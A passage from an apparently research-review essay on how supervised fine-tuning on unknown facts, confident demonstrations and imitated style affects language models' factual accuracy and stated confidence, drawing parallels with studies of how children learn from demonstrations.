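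Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant. Before fine-tuning, with five example biographies in the prompt, 53.1% of the facts in the model's biographies were correct, compared with 44.7% afterwards. A model trained on the base model's own answers to the same prompts reached 48.5%, so more than half of the drop occurred even without facts from an outside demonstrator.

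Length is a likely reason. After training on human answers, the model wrote biographies with an average of 21.1 correct facts instead of 15.3, but also 26.8 false ones instead of 13.5. On one of the two other sets of factual questions, the model trained on human answers was slightly more accurate than the model trained on self-written answers.

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three chat models of about 7 billion parameters to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. They trained some versions on correct reference texts from Wikipedia and others on each model's own texts, cut to the same number of claims to control for length. When the researchers removed claims that the reference texts did not support from the models' own texts, models trained on the remaining claims were 4 to 33 percentage points more accurate than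 models trained on the reference texts.

In a further control, the researchers kept self-written claims at random, so the training texts still contained many errors. Training on these texts still produced a more accurate model than training on the correct reference texts in six of the nine combinations of model and subject. This result is hard to explain if the truth of the demonstrations matters most. Unknown facts may not fully explain it, though, because self-written texts also match the model's usual wording and level of detail.

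*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) comes closest to testing Schulman's prediction about small models that learn from larger ones. After one pass of fine-tuning on answers from a 13-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter model gave 1,168 wrong answers on about 17,500 test questions, compared with 675 after one pass on answers from a model of its own size. Training on the larger model's answers also led to more correct answers, 8,390 instead of 7,205, because the model abstained less often. About 29% of the roughly 1,700 additional answers were wrong. This is consistent with the prediction, but the counts are unstable, ranging from 426 to 1,072 wrong answers after two to five passes on the smaller model's answers.

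### Models fine-tuned on scientific text

If demonstrations with unknown facts do harm, the harm might appear in models adapted to specialist fields. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher et al., 2026) evaluated 18 models, including seven fine-tuned on scientific text and the general models they were built on. Each model wrote a paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts from five broad fields, such as engineering and the life sciences, and then listed references for it.

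The science-tuned models did slightly worse as a group. On a scale from 0 to 1, their median score for factual support was 0.632 when checked against a survey paper, compared with 0.667 for the general models. The researchers also checked some of the models against evidence from web searches, where the science-tuned models scored 0.600 and the general models 0.647. In every pair, the science-tuned model had a lower rate of valid references. On average, the science-tuned models assigned lower probabilities to their own words but used more assertive language.

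The differences in factual support are small and vary between models. SciTulu-7B scored about the same as its starting model, and OpenScholar did better than its starting model on the web-based check. Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not measure which scientific facts each starting model lacked, and the developers of these models used different data and training methods. Unknown facts are therefore only one possible cause. The models may also have forgotten general knowledge or learned errors from the scientific texts.

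### Model size, question type and grading

Most of these experiments used small models. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, partly because sorting the facts takes a lot of computation. Dang and colleagues confirmed their main findings in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion. The same demonstrations would contain fewer unknown facts for a current frontier model, but it is unclear whether each unknown fact would do as much harm.

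The questions are also narrow. Nearly all are about a named person, place, work or concept, because answers to such questions are easiest to check. Dang and colleagues also tested questions that require a step of reasoning, such as whether two people studied subjects in the same field. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on these too, but they still depend on facts about named people. We can learn much less from these experiments about advice, explanations or computer code.

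Grading is fairly reliable for short answers. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and 90 of the 100 non-matching answers they inspected were wrong. Long answers are harder to grade. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared their automatic checkers with human judgments on a sample of 958 claims. The web-based checker matched the human judgments 69% of the time and the survey-based checker 61%, but the human annotators agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

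Random grading errors should mostly make differences between models harder to see, but a consistent preference for vague claims could create a difference. In a sample of about 100 claims, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found that those supported only by the model's internal signals tended to be less detailed than those supported only by the reference text. A model that learns from such claims may write that someone was born in Europe instead of naming the wrong city. A fact-check would count this as an improvement, and perhaps it is one, but the reader would also learn less.

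## Learned guessing or damaged memory: two explanations of the effect

Fine-tuning on unknown facts could make a model less accurate in two quite different ways. It could teach the model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge, as Gao, Schulman and Goldberg argued, and leave the stored facts intact. Or learning the new facts could damage similar facts that the model already stores, which researchers call interference. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations alongside a third, in which the model has limited room and new facts push out old ones. The three predict different patterns of error:

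| | Learned guessing | Interference | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | training rewards answers without knowledge | new facts disturb similar old ones | new facts take the place of old ones |
| Which old facts suffer | any, whatever the new facts look like | mainly those that resemble the new facts | any, once the model is nearly full |
| Questions the model could never answer | more guesses, fewer abstentions | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |

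### Room for new facts

Language models have a limited capacity for facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They calculated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take roughly a trillion parameters. Capacity therefore probably limits which facts a model learns in pretraining.

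Limited capacity is a less convincing explanation for the harm done by fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues ran most of their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could store about 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Naming one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million facts of the form "this place is in that country" would take less than 8 million bits. If each place also needs a 32-bit identifying label, the total is about 40 million bits, or 1.3% of the capacity. Even if the model were already full, storing these facts should displace little of what it had learned.

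### Invented towns and random codes

To separate the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions had the same wording in both conditions and the answers were real countries, so only the place names differed. The researchers then tested the model on held-out facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning.

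They varied the number of new facts from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the model learned all of them every time. With a million places that had name-like labels, accuracy on the held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random codes as labels, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Replacing the answers, which were real countries, with invented names or codes made little difference, so the harm depended on the places' labels and hardly at all on the answers.

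This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, since a random code should take up at least as much room as a name. It also counts against the version of learned guessing that Kaplan and colleagues tested, which predicts similar harm from any unknown fact. But a model might learn a narrower habit. Learning to guess about places with strange codes may not change how it answers a question about Milan.

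A further experiment makes this reply harder to sustain. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random code, which gave them four degrees of resemblance. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

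| Name of the place | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises steadily with similarity. A habit of guessing could produce the same pattern if it spreads more readily to similar names, so the result does not rule out learned guessing altogether. But it does show that any explanation must take into account how the model represents the subjects of the facts.

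Kaplan and colleagues also tracked how the model's representations of the held-out subjects changed during fine-tuning, measuring the change in a middle layer as one minus the similarity to the starting point. The representations moved by about 5% in the first pass through the data, whether the new places had name-like labels or codes. The researchers attribute this to the model learning the question format. The movement then stopped with codes but continued to about 11% with name-like labels. A training method that keeps the model's outputs close to their earlier values held the movement near 5% even with name-like labels, and prevented most of the forgetting.

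### How a fact about Bergadena can change an answer about Milan

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues use a simplified model of memory. Each subject *x* has a key *k*_x, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer *y* has a direction *u*_y in the model's output. If *f(x)* is the stored answer for subject *x*, the memory is a sum with one term for every stored fact:

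$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}$$

For a question about Milan, the model gives each country the score

$$s_y(\text{Milan})=u_y^{\top}\,W\,k_{\text{Milan}}$$

and answers with the highest-scoring country. If all the keys were at right angles to one another, only Milan's own term would contribute to the score. In practice the keys of similar subjects overlap, so facts about other towns contribute a little as well.

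Now suppose the model trains on the statement that Bergadena is in Greece. One small training step changes the memory by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step makes Greece more likely for Bergadena and the model's other candidates less likely. But the model uses the same memory for Milan, so each country's score for Milan changes too:

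$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan})=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\times\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\;k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

The part before the multiplication sign depends on the answers, and the part after it is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are similar, the training step raises Greece relative to Italy almost as much for Milan as for Bergadena. If the new place is a code whose key barely overlaps with Milan's, the same step has almost no effect on the answers for Milan.

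One step will rarely change the answer, because Italy starts with a lead. With many new facts, the answers point to different countries and the changes partly cancel, like steps in a random walk. Their typical total therefore grows with the square root of the number of facts, *M*. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at

$$\Pr(\text{forget})\approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{M\,\overline{\rho^2}/d}}\right)$$

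where *m* is Italy's lead, the term with the bar is the average squared overlap between the new keys and Milan's, *d* is the number of dimensions in a key, and *g* is a decreasing function. To see what this means, suppose each new fact moves Italy's lead up or down at random by an amount equal to the overlap. After 100 facts with an overlap of 0.7, the lead has typically moved by 0.7 × 10 = 7. With an overlap of 0.1 it has moved by 1, and it would take 4,900 facts to move it by 7.

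The formula implies that the model should forget more of the facts it had learned less well, since their lead is smaller. This fits the results on real questions. Fine-tuning on unknown facts lowered accuracy by 13 points on facts the model had recalled reliably, and by 21 points on facts it had recalled with only some prompts.

The derivation treats the keys as fixed, although they move during the experiments. It also assumes that each new fact has a different answer and that none of these is the answer to the held-out question, whereas the same countries come up repeatedly in the experiments.

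The measured similarities also do not fit the formula directly. A million codes with an average similarity of 0.45 give a total squared overlap of at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, the total cannot exceed 10,000, however similar they are to real cities. The formula would therefore predict more forgetting from the codes, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Perhaps much of the 0.45 is similarity that all inputs share and that training can compensate for. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but even that seems to require a better measure of overlap when the number of facts varies.

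### Erased facts and lost access

A model that wrongly places Milan in Greece may still have the right answer stored. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the errors they measured may reflect poorer recall rather than lost knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this spurious forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They argue that a model that performs worse after further training has often kept its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to the task.

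In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts, then partly returned, and later declined slowly. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about group A, so the collapse could not have erased the facts that came back.

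Using a simplified memory, Palit and colleagues found that the collapse came from training pushing all the old representations together toward the kind of answer that the new facts had in common. This shift hid the old answers but mostly preserved the differences between the representations. The slow decline came from changes to individual facts, and it lasted. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update.

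When the new people's details overlapped with those of both groups, the decline was slow and steady, with no collapse and recovery. Kaplan and colleagues spread their answers roughly evenly over the countries, which is closer to this case. Most of the losses they measured may therefore be lasting, but they did not try to restore the lost facts.

Dang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when producing the next one. They measured how much the model attended to a person's name as it began to state a fact about that person. Fine-tuning on unknown facts reduced this attention, and accuracy fell with it. Both fell fastest when the training data contained no known facts of the relevant type, such as where people went to university.

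The model may learn to disregard the name when the name doesn't help it predict the answer. If it doesn't already know the university of anyone in the training data, it can do little better than give a plausible university for every name. This would be learned guessing, but it would also damage the model's ability to give answers it previously could. Examples of the same type that the model already knows would protect against this, because the name would still help it predict those answers.

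Dang and colleagues tested the role of attention by penalizing changes in the attention layers' outputs. The penalty considerably reduced the losses on the affected type of fact and on real Wikidata questions. However, attention to the names in the Wikidata questions fell further under the penalty, so reduced attention to names cannot be the whole mechanism.

In another experiment, they trained the model on reasoning questions about people it did not know, then tested it on people it did know. They varied the wording and the meaning of the test questions separately:

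| Test question compared with the training question | Example, after training on whether a birth year is odd | Average drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | whether the birth year is odd | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | the same question, slightly shortened | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | whether the birth year is even | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | a long paraphrase of the original | 6.7 |
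| Different wording and meaning | how many years apart two people were born | 5.9 |

If training had erased the birth years, rewording the question should not have helped much. The difference suggests that training mostly harmed the model's ability to recall them when the question was worded in a familiar way. However, the model may have already done worse on the unfamiliar wordings before this training, which would leave less room for a drop.

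Further training on known facts can also undo much of the damage. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up the last 20% of the data. On questions about the invented people, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained only on known facts, and on the Wikidata questions it was slightly more accurate. Shuffling the same examples together gave worse results. Accuracy recovered even on types of fact that the final examples did not cover, which is hard to explain if the unknown facts had overwritten the old ones.

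Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, concluded instead that fine-tuning on new facts mainly damaged the feed-forward layers, where language models appear to store many of their facts. They trained small models on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones, but the attention patterns changed little. The researchers also reproduced the main results in a network without attention.

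Both findings may be right about their own models. Zucchet and colleagues trained from scratch on biographies and fine-tuned on the same kind of text, whereas Dang and colleagues taught a general language model to answer short questions. Attention to the name may be easier to disrupt when the form of the task is new. If the collapse also occurs without changes in attention, those changes cannot be necessary for it.

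### Questions the model could never answer

Kaplan and colleagues, like Gekhman and colleagues, count hallucinations only in the narrow sense. Their results therefore leave out questions the model could never answer, such as those about Maja Jager, and learned guessing mainly concerns these questions.

The test is also unlikely to reveal a habit of guessing, because a model that has become readier to guess can still answer correctly about a place it knows, such as Milan. The random codes may therefore have encouraged guessing about unfamiliar places without lowering the score on familiar ones. Even a model trained only on known facts learns always to give an answer, because every training example in these experiments has one. Kaplan and colleagues have good evidence that interference destroys or hides knowledge, but they did not measure whether the model became less willing to admit ignorance.

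Interference can explain why a correct answer becomes a wrong one, but not why Kang and colleagues could turn wrong answers into abstentions by changing only the responses to unfamiliar training questions. It also does not readily explain why Becker and colleagues' models refused far less often after training on unknown claims, even though the number of demonstrated refusals was the same. The simplest explanation for both results is that the model learns how to respond when it lacks the knowledge.

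The effect's spread to question types absent from training fits either explanation, though Gekhman and colleagues interpreted it as a sign of guessing. Questions about who founded a company and where a town is may share little meaning but still share wording or contain similar names.

One result from Kaplan and colleagues fits none of the three explanations well. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered about 15 to 17% of questions on weakly known facts. This fell to 4 or 5% after training only on facts the model reliably knew, but only to about 14% after training on a mixture that included unknown facts. The first training set had no new facts to interfere with old ones, and adding unknown facts seems to have protected the weakly known ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice at easy recall makes weakly known facts harder to retrieve.

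Learned guessing and interference can easily occur together. Training on a demonstration that contains a fact the model doesn't know can change memory the model also uses for similar subjects, and can reward it for answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues say that their three explanations are not mutually exclusive. Current evidence better supports interference as the explanation for errors about facts the model used to recall, and learned guessing for errors on questions it could never answer.

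To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on unknown facts about name-like places and another on unknown facts about random codes, with the same number of demonstrated abstentions in each set. They would then ask both copies about real places the model could locate before fine-tuning and real places it never could, and let them abstain. If interference causes the effect, training on name-like places should make the model lose more of the answers it used to get right. If the model learns a general habit of guessing, both sets should make it answer more often about places it never knew than a copy trained only on known facts does.

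The model could still learn a habit that it applies only to codes. A stricter test would use invented names that the model clearly recognizes as places but represents very differently from the places it is tested on. The researchers could also retrain each copy briefly on unrelated known facts to see which lost answers return.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Neither explanation accounts for the guesses that models make before SFT. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models became overconfident about people they had never encountered as soon as they began to learn facts about others. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason why base models make such errors, by linking the task of producing true statements to the easier task of recognizing them. If *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, they prove that

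$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The misclassification rate is the model's error rate when classifying statements as true or false, on a test of half true statements and half random errors. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small.

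Suppose a model has never read about a particular person and is tested on their birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. Here δ is 0, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A date picked at random would also be wrong about 99.7% of the time. The model makes these errors without any fine-tuning or interference, because it never had the information.

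Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and abstentions earn none, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who use these scores to choose between models will tend to favor the one that guesses, regardless of what its demonstrations taught it.

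Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard against errors. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, a version of the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

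Without the safeguard, the models guessed too often even when told the penalties. When the penalty for an error was three points or more, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. This overconfidence could come from any stage of their training, and the experiment does not isolate SFT's contribution.

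## What else demonstrations pass on: style, confidence and unneeded steps

SFT trains a model to match the length, layout and tone of an example answer as well as its factual content. Some of these features are easier to copy than facts, because a model can write a numbered list or begin with "certainly" without knowing anything about the subject. Children also learn more from a demonstration than the action itself, including how far to trust the demonstrator and whether there is anything left to discover.

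### Style without the knowledge behind it

In early 2023, several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning small open models on its answers, and some announced that their models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

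About 70 crowd workers compared the answers of an imitation model and ChatGPT to 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers then measured style and accuracy separately. In the style rows below, the last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, so it shows how closely ChatGPT matches itself:

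| | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on factual questions, 7-billion model | 17 | 10 | 31 |
| Score on factual questions, 13-billion model | 20 | 15 | 31 |

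The imitation models' answers were almost as close in style to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's answers are to one another, but their scores on factual questions fell further below ChatGPT's. Style may explain part of that drop, because the test counted only exact matches with a short reference answer, and a model that has learned to reply in paragraphs can give the right answer and still fail. But imitation did not improve the models' results on exam questions or programming problems either.

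The crowd workers missed this because they were not experts in the subject matter and had little except the presentation to go by. When asked how one type of reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge, showed the same trends. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier studies to support the view that a confident tone raises readers' trust even in wrong answers.

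Copying a demonstrator's style can be useful. The imitation models also picked up ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text, although nobody had trained them separately to do so.

Models can also gain accuracy from imitation if the training data is narrow enough. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate roughly 6,000 short factual questions with answers, and training on these raised the two scores from 17 to 22 and from 20 to 27. Some of this gain may come from learning the short format used in the test.

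Later work has obtained larger gains with self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra material, such as an expert's solution, while the student is given only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions from 31% to 49%. The 2023 result therefore applies to copying a much stronger model broadly from a modest amount of text, and does not show that a student can learn only style.

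### Whom children believe

In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014), 96 four- and five-year-olds preferred to believe a confident person over a hesitant one. When the confident person had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, older children were more likely than younger ones to believe the hesitant person.

It is harder to notice that someone's confidence carries no information. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an earlier experiment in which two witnesses to an accident were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Both then reported further facts with confidence. Adults believed the second witness, but 5- and 6-year-olds believed the first. Distracted adults also believed the first, which suggests that tracking whether a speaker's confidence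 matches their accuracy takes effort.

*Young children prefer to learn from people who are consistently accurate*, a summary from the University of British Columbia, reports a more favorable result for even younger children. Four- and five-year-olds avoided learning from people with a history of overconfidence. Their task may have been easier. The underlying study, *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, defined calibration by whether a speaker was confident only when informed, and a child may find it easier to remember that someone was sure without having looked than to keep a tally of right and wrong answers.

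All these experiments measured whom children believed. They did not measure whether a child who accepts a confident adult's claim will repeat it with the same confidence, which would be the closer parallel to SFT. Children's selectivity has no counterpart in standard SFT, which trains the model to match every demonstrator equally, however often that demonstrator has been wrong.

### How fine-tuning sets a model's stated confidence

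Researchers can test whether demonstrations set a model's confidence separately from its accuracy by changing only the confidence in the training data. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, did this with Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers. They had the model answer trivia questions and rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then fine-tuned copies of its base model on 10,000 of these responses. One copy trained on the original confidence figures. For another, the researchers replaced each figure with an estimate from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state just before it answers to predict whether the answer will be right.

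They compared the students by calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. On three sets of questions unlike the training set, the student trained on the original confidence figures had a calibration error of 0.522. Replacing the figures reduced the error to 0.129, and also giving the confidence tokens extra weight during training lowered it to 0.113. All three students answered about 28% of the questions correctly, so the demonstrated confidence strongly affected their stated confidence but had almost no effect on their accuracy.

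The probe's confidence estimates produced a better student than labels based on the share of attempts at each question that the model got right. This share was the more accurate label on the training questions, but the student trained on it had a calibration error of 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they come from the model's own internal state. The true success rate also varies in ways that this state does not reflect, so the student can memorize it for the training questions but cannot work it out for new ones.

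Two further students support this explanation. One learned from confidence figures that ranked the training responses by the probe but took their values from the true success rates, and its error was 0.145. The other learned from the true ranking with the probe's values, and its error was 0.233. A confidence figure can therefore be correct and still be a poor demonstration, much like a correct birthplace that the model has no way of knowing. However, when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, neither the probe nor the student trained on it detects the mistake.

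Confidence can also pass from a teacher that has good grounds for it to a student that has none. In self-distillation, write μ(*x*) for the student's chance of answering question *x* correctly, and μ_T(*x*, *z*) for the teacher's chance when it also sees the extra material *z*. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the material helps, then on average

$$\mu_T(x,z)-\mu(x)>0$$

Suppose a teacher with access to a worked solution is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence. A student trained on its answers learns to state 95% confidence too, even if it is right only 40% of the time without the solution. The teacher's confidence was justified because it had the solution, which the student lacks.

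Their measurements agree with this only in part. The figures below are percentages before and after self-distillation on expert demonstrations:

| Model and task | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 31.0 → 49.1 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, use of software tools | 64.7 → 67.6 | 97.1 → 99.6 | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 33.8 → 45.2 | 83.1 → 88.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 |
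| Olmo-3-7B, use of software tools | 54.4 → 67.6 | 91.1 → 98.1 | 36.7 → 30.5 |

Stated confidence rose after the training in all four cases, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed, even though Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training makes overconfidence worse. There was a clearer loss, though not in every case, in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on software tools, the chance that a correct answer had a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, because the model now gave nearly every answer with near-total confidence. For Olmo on the same task, the figure rose.

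A student model can also learn overconfidence from the probabilities its teacher assigns to answers. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher gave its preferred option on multiple-choice questions an average probability of 74.5% but was right 44.7% of the time. A student trained to match those probabilities gave its preferred option 48% on average and was right 26.6% of the time. When the targets came from a better-calibrated probe of the teacher's internal state, the student's average probability fell to 35.5% and its accuracy rose to 29.4%.

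It is less clear which training texts teach a model to sound sure. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked models to answer questions and then state the probability that each answer was correct. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts about the same subject and ten with similar confidence wording, and estimated which set had more influence on the stated probability. They estimated influence by checking how closely a training step on each text would align with a step toward stating that probability.

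For OLMo2-13B, the texts on the subject won 0.78 comparisons for every one they lost, so generic talk of confidence seemed to matter more. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42, which suggests the opposite. Xia and colleagues warn that such estimates are noisy for single examples, and opposite results from two related models only weakly support any general claim.

Better-calibrated statements of confidence also don't necessarily reflect better self-knowledge. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state how often its own repeated answers were correct. The planned version of the experiment failed, but a version modified afterwards succeeded. The researchers caution that this success shows only that the model can produce a useful confidence figure, not that its underlying ability to judge itself has changed.

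### What a demonstration leaves out

Learners can also draw conclusions from what a demonstrator doesn't do. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. For some children, the experimenter said she would show how the toy worked and made it squeak. For others she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten something. A third group saw her discover the squeak apparently by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. She then left each child to play:

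| | Taught | Taught, then interrupted | Accidental discovery | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Share of playtime spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |

The taught children tried fewer things and found fewer functions. This was a sensible response to teaching, according to Bonawitz and colleagues, because a helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them. They model this with two linked rules, one for the learner and one for the teacher, where *h* is a hypothesis about the toy and *d* is the demonstration:

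$$P_L(h\mid d)\propto P_T(d\mid h)\,P_L(h),\qquad P_T(d\mid h)\propto P_L(h\mid d)$$

The learner considers which demonstration a teacher would choose if a hypothesis *h* were true, assuming the teacher chooses each demonstration in proportion to how strongly the learner would then believe *h*. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that a toy only squeaks or that it also lights up. If the toy squeaks by accident, the probability of a light stays at 50%. A teacher who knows about the light could show only the squeak, leaving the child at 50%, or show both and make the child certain, so she shows only the squeak one time in three. If the toy only squeaks, she can show only the squeak. A child who sees her show only the squeak should therefore lower the probability of a light to (1/3)/(1 + 1/3), or 25%. If teacher and child each expect the other to reason this way, further rounds of reasoning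 lower it to 17%, then 12.5%, and so on toward zero.

In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing the experimenter teach another child, but not after seeing her teach an adult. This fits the model, since a teacher chooses what to show based on what the pupil already knows, and another child probably knows about as much as the observer.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found a limit to the effect. They gave 148 preschoolers a similar toy and let some of them find its first function themselves before telling them that this was how to play with it. These children did not explore significantly less than children who had received no instruction, whereas children who had watched a demonstration with the same comment did. The planned comparison of functions discovered missed the corrected threshold for significance, but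 the comparison of kinds of action passed it. Teaching seems to narrow children's exploration mainly when the adult shows them the function instead of letting them find it.

Language models learn from their demonstrations how much to write. SFT usually trains the model to predict where a response ends, so a one-line answer teaches it to stop after one line. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined example about Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a car in Great Britain. One demonstration gives details about her life that the model may not know, and the other states only that she died in a motor accident. When asked about the former first lady Edith Wilson, a model trained on the first kind of answer gives the wrong husband, dates and earlier job. A model trained on the second kind answers that she was a former first lady.

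Real models behave similarly. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning on human-written answers made a model's biographies much longer, and most of the added claims were false. The demonstrations had taught the model to attempt more detail than its knowledge could support.

A narrow demonstration has opposite effects on accuracy in the two cases. Children who stop exploring miss functions they could have found. A model that stops early avoids errors, though it may also leave out things it knows. The children also responded to the demonstrator's reason for stopping, and explored more when the experimenter broke off to do something else. Standard SFT doesn't account for the reason, so the update is the same whether a crowd worker wrote one sentence because it was enough or because the shift was ending.

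### Unneeded steps

The closest parallel to tapping on a puzzle box would be a pointless step in a worked answer that the model could recognize as pointless but reproduces anyway. The summary paragraphs in the ChatGPT experiment are fairly similar. In cases where ChatGPT wrote one, LLaMA did so only 2% of the time before imitation training and 48% afterward. A summary at the end of a short answer usually adds no information, but it may still help a reader. Whether it is unnecessary depends on the assumed goal, as it does for the actions children copy.

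The training loss makes such copying likely. Suppose that half of the demonstrations end with a summary, and treat adding one as a single yes-or-no choice. A model that adds a summary 2% of the time has an average loss of about 1.97, while one that adds it half the time has a loss of about 0.69, even if no reader needs the summary. The habit would make answers longer, and the model might make more errors if it has to say more.

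Unlike unneeded steps, wrong steps can change the answer. Xi and colleagues left wrong answers in their training data. In one example, the model reasons its way to York as the European City of Culture in 1990, when the right answer was Glasgow. When they fine-tuned the original reasoning model on such data, rather than the base model, accuracy on the trivia questions stayed at 72.9% for Qwen and fell from 66.4% to 64.4% for Ministral-3-8B.

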